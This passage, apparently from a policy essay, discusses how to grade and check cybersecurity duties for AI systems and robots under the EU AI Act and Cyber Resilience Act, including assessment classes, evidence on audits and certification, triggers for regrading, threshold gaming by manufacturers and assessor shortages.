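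The amendments also narrowed the term "safety component". The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI used only for convenience, performance or similar purposes unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The wording mentions failure and malfunction but not attack. A humanoid robot's conversation feature may look like a convenience, but an attacker who jailbreaks it could direct the robot's arms. It's unclear whether regulators would count that as a malfunction.

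Under another change, high-risk systems that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, count as meeting the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15. Manufacturers then don't have to prove the same thing twice, and a general product law will often determine how much security a high-risk AI system needs.

### Cost and competitiveness

Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, comprehensive ways to restrict combinations of robot capabilities without harming a country's competitiveness. The strength, mobility and dexterity that make a robot useful to its owner also make it useful to an attacker. Strict rules in one country could also help manufacturers elsewhere, and Vermeer and colleagues worry that Chinese companies already lead the market for humanoids. Perlo and colleagues add that heavy liability could discourage useful products, and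 that companies may compete on safety without new laws, as Apple has competed on privacy.

One reply is that strict duties would apply to few machines. Vermeer and colleagues think robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing good practice, properly applied, could control most of the risk. In the worked table, only the truck and the water plant agent have strict machine duties, and the chatbot and the toy have light duties at most. Separate grades also cost less than a high-water mark because companies don't have to protect against harms their systems can't cause.

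A second reply is that rules cost less to adopt early than late. Vermeer and colleagues argue that robot designs and standards are still fairly easy and cheap to change, but will become harder to change as robots spread. A separate motor limiter, for example, costs much less to include in a design than to add to robots already in customers' homes. Perlo and colleagues consider the opposite view, that short battery life and limited computing will hold robots back and leave more time, but they expect research to remove those limits, perhaps quickly if AI helps design the hardware.

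Competition from abroad matters less if the rules cover every robot sold in a country, including imports, as Vermeer and colleagues suggest. Domestic companies would still bear extra costs in export markets with looser rules. Market pressure may reward safety, but Perlo and colleagues expect the rush to sell products to undermine it.

The objection about fixed costs is harder to answer. If securing and certifying a robot model costs $2 million, a company that sells 10,000 units pays $200 per unit, while one that sells 500 pays $4,000. The EU has tried to reduce this burden. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million can now use simplified documents and more proportionate quality checks. The amended Act still requires these companies to provide the same level of protection as larger ones.

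## Checking compliance and revising the grade

A regulator can demand the same protection from small and large companies but check some more closely than others, as card companies do with merchants. Checks are expensive, so it makes sense to concentrate them where a false claim of compliance would do the most harm. A grade can therefore set both the controls a system needs and the proof of compliance its owner must give.

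### Three levels of proof

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set up a framework for security certificates with three assurance levels. Each level covers a kind of attack and requires a minimum check.

| Assurance level | Attacks the product should resist | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known, basic ones | Review of the technical documents |
| Substantial | Known ones, by people with limited skills and resources | Search for publicly known flaws, tests that the security functions work |
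| High | State-of-the-art ones, by people with significant skills and resources | The same, plus attempts by experts to break in |

Suppose a robot has a chip that checks the signature on every command. At the basic level, a reviewer reads the maker's description of the chip, and the maker may do this review itself if the certification scheme allows it. At the substantial level, a laboratory sends the chip genuine and forged commands. At the high level, specialists try to extract its secret key. The chip may be identical in all three cases, but the buyer has better evidence at each higher level that it works.

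### How the Cyber Resilience Act sorts products

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) grades the compliance checks for most connected products sold in the EU. All of these products must meet the same essential requirements, to a degree that depends on their risks. A product's class mainly determines who checks its compliance. The law firm CMS gives examples in its guide *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*.

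| Class | Examples | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Smart TV, connected coffee machine | The maker |
| Important, Class I | Password manager, home router, smart door lock, baby monitor | The maker, if it follows an approved standard or certification scheme, and otherwise an outside body |
| Important, Class II | Firewall, tamper-resistant chip | An outside body |
| Critical | Smart meter gateway, smartcard | A certification body once the Commission requires a certificate, and until then the same routes as Class II |

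An outside body can examine the design and a sample, and the maker must then keep production consistent with them. Alternatively, the body can approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system. For critical products, the Commission can require a certificate at the substantial level or higher.

The Class I route depends on standards that are mostly unfinished. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu's *Commission Published Its First Official Guidance on Applying the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported in July that the EU had not yet formally recognised any standard for this purpose. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first standard, which sets out general principles, appeared on November 18, 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation. Standards for particular products will follow. If the one for door locks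 is late, lock makers will need an outside body to check compliance by December 11, 2027, when the main duties begin.

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, including those affecting products they had already sold. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the 72-hour notice for an incident. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*.

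The law counts a flaw as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. The hacker who shouted slurs through Ecovacs vacuums would meet that test, but the researchers who published the Unitree Bluetooth flaw would not, so their work alone would not have triggered the 24-hour reporting deadline. The deadline is also hard to enforce because, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU's reporting platform does not yet record when a maker became aware of an exploited flaw.

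### Where robots and AI products fall

National Law Review's *Cyber Resilience Act* includes connected machinery among the products that the law covers, so most robots with a network connection are in scope. A product's class depends on its core functionality, meaning the main features it needs for its intended purpose. The Commission's 2022 draft put robot controllers in Class II, but the final law does not list them. The likely results are odd:

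| Product | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Robot vacuum, warehouse robot or home humanoid | Default |
| Toy robot that talks with children over the internet | Class I |
| Smart-home voice assistant | Class I |
| Chatbot in a phone app | Default, including the maker's server behind it |
| Chatbot used only through a browser | Not covered |
| Driverless truck | Not covered, because vehicle rules apply |

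The toy needs a stricter check than a 600 kg warehouse robot. A smart door lock is in Class I, but a humanoid that can open the door is probably in the default class. Building a Class I camera into the humanoid would not change that, because under the law a listed component does not by itself put the whole product in a higher class. The Machinery Regulation covers the warehouse robot's physical hazards, but makers can assess most machines themselves under that law too.

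The Commission could reduce the mismatch by adding robots to the list of important products, normally with a transition of at least 12 months. The criteria for the list already include functions that could harm users' health or safety, or damage many other products, through direct manipulation. A national government cannot add its own cybersecurity requirements as a condition of sale, but a hospital or government agency may set additional requirements for the robots it buys or uses.

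If a product also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, that law's assessment generally applies. The Cyber Resilience Act makes an exception for important and critical products that need an outside check, so their makers can't use the AI Act to replace that check with a self-assessment.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act only partly covers central servers. A service that lets owners steer a robot from their phones counts as part of the product, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidance of July 2026 excludes systems for distributing security updates. The law still requires makers to distribute updates securely, but an assessor who examines the robot may never look at the update server, which could compromise the whole fleet.

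### Whether graded requirements reduce harm

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has two levels of checking for the same five controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user accounts and protection against malware. At the lower level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing, according to the UK government. In the year to June 2025, certification bodies issued 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates.

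In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a 2024 speech, the UK's cybersecurity minister reported that certified organisations were 92% less likely than others to make an insurance claim. An earlier figure of 80% came from comparing organisations with the same insurance policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). That comparison removes differences between policies but not between customers. Certified organisations are unusual, since just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record.

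Careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate and less likely to suffer a breach. Suppose that the certificate has no effect, and that careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 firms each year while careless ones make 14. If every certified firm is careful, but only a tenth of the others are, the uncertified group makes 12.7 claims per 1,000, so certified firms make 92% fewer. This example assumes a very large gap between careful and careless firms, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the true effect could be much smaller than 92%. The 92% figure also combines both levels of the scheme, so it doesn't show whether independent testing helps.

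The evidence that self-assessments can be wrong is clearer. In 2019 the US Defense Department's inspector general examined nine contractors required to protect controlled information and found failures at all nine, including weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication. The auditors did not pick the nine at random, so the result can't give a failure rate for the whole industry.

In 2021, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110. According to the Justice Department, a consultant told the company in 2022 that the correct score was −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. The company did not correct its reported score until 2023, after the government had served a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025. Enforcement cases like this one show how large the error can be, but they are probably among the worst.

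Outside assessments can also miss problems or go out of date. The retailer Target passed its card-security assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing data on 40 million cards. Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years fully met the card-security standard when the breach happened, and that four in five companies failed an interim check between annual assessments. If breaches struck at random, about a fifth of the victims should have been compliant, so Verizon's result suggests that compliance helps. But it may overstate the benefit, because investigators who know about a breach search harder for lapses than annual assessors do.

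Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2018) used a stronger design to study American hospitals, which could attest that they met federal standards for electronic health records, including data protection. They matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how their breaches changed over time. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose and later fell, and deliberate breaches by insiders showed no link to attestation. Matching can't remove unmeasured differences between hospitals, but the result suggests that a one-off attestation has a limited effect.

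The Cyber Resilience Act could produce better evidence, because makers must start reporting exploited flaws 15 months before its main duties begin in December 2027. Researchers could compare reports from before and after that date, and between the default class and Class I. However, makers will probably become better at noticing attacks, which would increase the number of reports even if products became safer.

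### How a grade goes out of date

A grade can become wrong while the machine looks the same. For example, after a model update, a humanoid that could only carry boxes may be able to turn valves, including the one on a chlorine tank.

A memory feature changes the data grade in the same way. Suppose a hospital chatbot talks to 200 new patients a day and deletes each conversation immediately. If an update makes it keep the conversations, it passes the Justice Department's threshold of 10,000 people on the 51st day after the update. Growth alone can also push a system past a threshold. If each home robot enrols three faces, the maker's server passes 1,000 faces when the 334th robot connects.

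Changes outside the system, such as better attack tools and newly published models, matter too. A regulator therefore needs both triggers for unscheduled reviews and a fixed expiry date in case the triggers miss a change.

### Existing triggers for review

UN Regulation 156, the companion to Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, covers software updates. A carmaker needs a certificate for its update process, valid for at most three years. The carmaker must record whether each update affects an approved system, or adds, alters or enables a function the vehicle lacked when the authority approved it. It must submit any update that affects the approval to the authority. Inspectors can use software identification numbers to check whether a car runs an approved version.

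Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a change to a product is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. The product then counts as new and needs a fresh assessment, and whoever made the change takes on the maker's duties. A security patch that lowers risk and leaves the purpose unchanged does not normally count as substantial. *The new CRA guidance in practice*, an analysis by the consultancy SCHUTZWERK, warns that even a small convenience such as a persistent login can count if it exposes new data. Adding a memory feature to an AI system can expose new data in much the same way.

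The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* explains that, for products already on the market when the law applies, only the substantially modified part must comply. The industry group welcomed this because having to bring the whole product up to standard could discourage security fixes. But if a humanoid robot sold in 2026 gets a new AI model in 2028 that lets it use power tools, its maker might have to assess the new model but not a flaw in the old Bluetooth radio.

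Since 2022, US law has let makers of AI medical devices get changes authorised in advance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker submits a plan that describes the intended changes, the tests each one must pass, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. A company could use a plan to retrain an image-reading model on scans from more hospitals, but not to give the device a new medical purpose.

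The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider planned and documented at the first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that AI systems change often. It reported in June that EU officials were still writing guidelines on substantial modification.

### Events that should reopen a grade

The following list for AI systems is an inference from these schemes and from the ways a grade goes out of date. It isn't part of any current law.

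| Event | Example | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, permission or skill | A humanoid learns to turn valves | Physical grade |
| Change to a safety limit or the part that enforces it | A warehouse raises a robot's speed cap | Physical grade |
| New memory, longer retention or new outgoing data | A chatbot starts to remember patients | Data grade |
| New users or place of work | A cleaning robot moves from a corridor to an archive | Both |
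| Growth past a threshold | The 334th home robot connects | Grade of the central server |
| New controller or supplier | A foreign company takes over remote driving | Attacker tier, checks on staff |
| Breach or newly published attack | Researchers release a tool that hijacks the robot | Controls, attacker tier |
| Expiry date | Three years pass, or one year in the top grade | Everything |

Some of these events happen after the sale, so both operators and manufacturers would need a duty to report them. A change that raises the grade should take effect only after the stricter controls are in place. An urgent security patch should go out immediately, with any review afterwards. A lower grade should take effect only once an assessor confirms it, because the owner benefits from the reduction.

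A company that retrains its models every month could use a plan like the FDA's. A warehouse operator might agree in advance that it can retrain its robots for new shelf layouts if they pass the same collision tests, get no new tools and keep the same motor limiter. The limiter matters because the tests may miss a skill that nobody expected the model to gain.

### Gaming the thresholds

A maker can avoid a review by dividing a large change into small ones. For example, ten updates that each raise a robot's top speed by 5% together raise it by 63% and its kinetic energy by 165%. The assessor should therefore compare each update with the version that received the grade, not with the previous update.

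Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker can also influence a product's class by how it describes the product. A patrol robot sold as a security camera on wheels may fall in Class I, while the same machine sold as a delivery assistant is in the default class. The authorities can look at advertisements and documents as well as the label. Grades based on measured capacities, such as load, reach and data retention, would be harder to change through marketing.

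Assessors can help companies cheat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly selected factories for a system in which auditors were assigned, paid from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated as a check. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than the insurance figures, although measuring smoke is easier than judging whether an AI-controlled robot is secure. A regulator could assign and pay robot assessors in the same way.

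### Too few assessors

Strict checking fails if there are too few assessors to do it. In its 2024 rule for CMMC, the US Defense Department estimated that about 76,000 companies would eventually need a Level 2 certificate from a private assessor. The certificates last three years, so assessors would have to complete about 25,000 assessments a year. If 100 assessment firms each completed 50 a year, they would finish only 5,000. Officials would then have to delay the requirement, extend old certificates or accept hurried work.

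The EU could face a similar shortage in 2027 if standards are not ready and Class I products have to go to outside bodies for assessment. Under the law, member states must promote cybersecurity training so that those bodies can find staff. Assessors of robots also need to understand motors and machine learning, and few people know all three fields.

A regulator with few assessors could reserve them for systems in the top grades, such as servers that command large fleets, and check lower grades at random. In theory, a random check deters cheating when the chance of a check multiplied by the fine exceeds what the company saves by leaving out a control. With a 2% chance and a fine of €15 million, the expected penalty is €300,000. That would deter a company from skipping a €200,000 motor limiter, but not from skipping €1 million of work on its update system. The calculation assumes that the inspector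 finds the omission, that the regulator imposes the full fine, and that the company can pay it.
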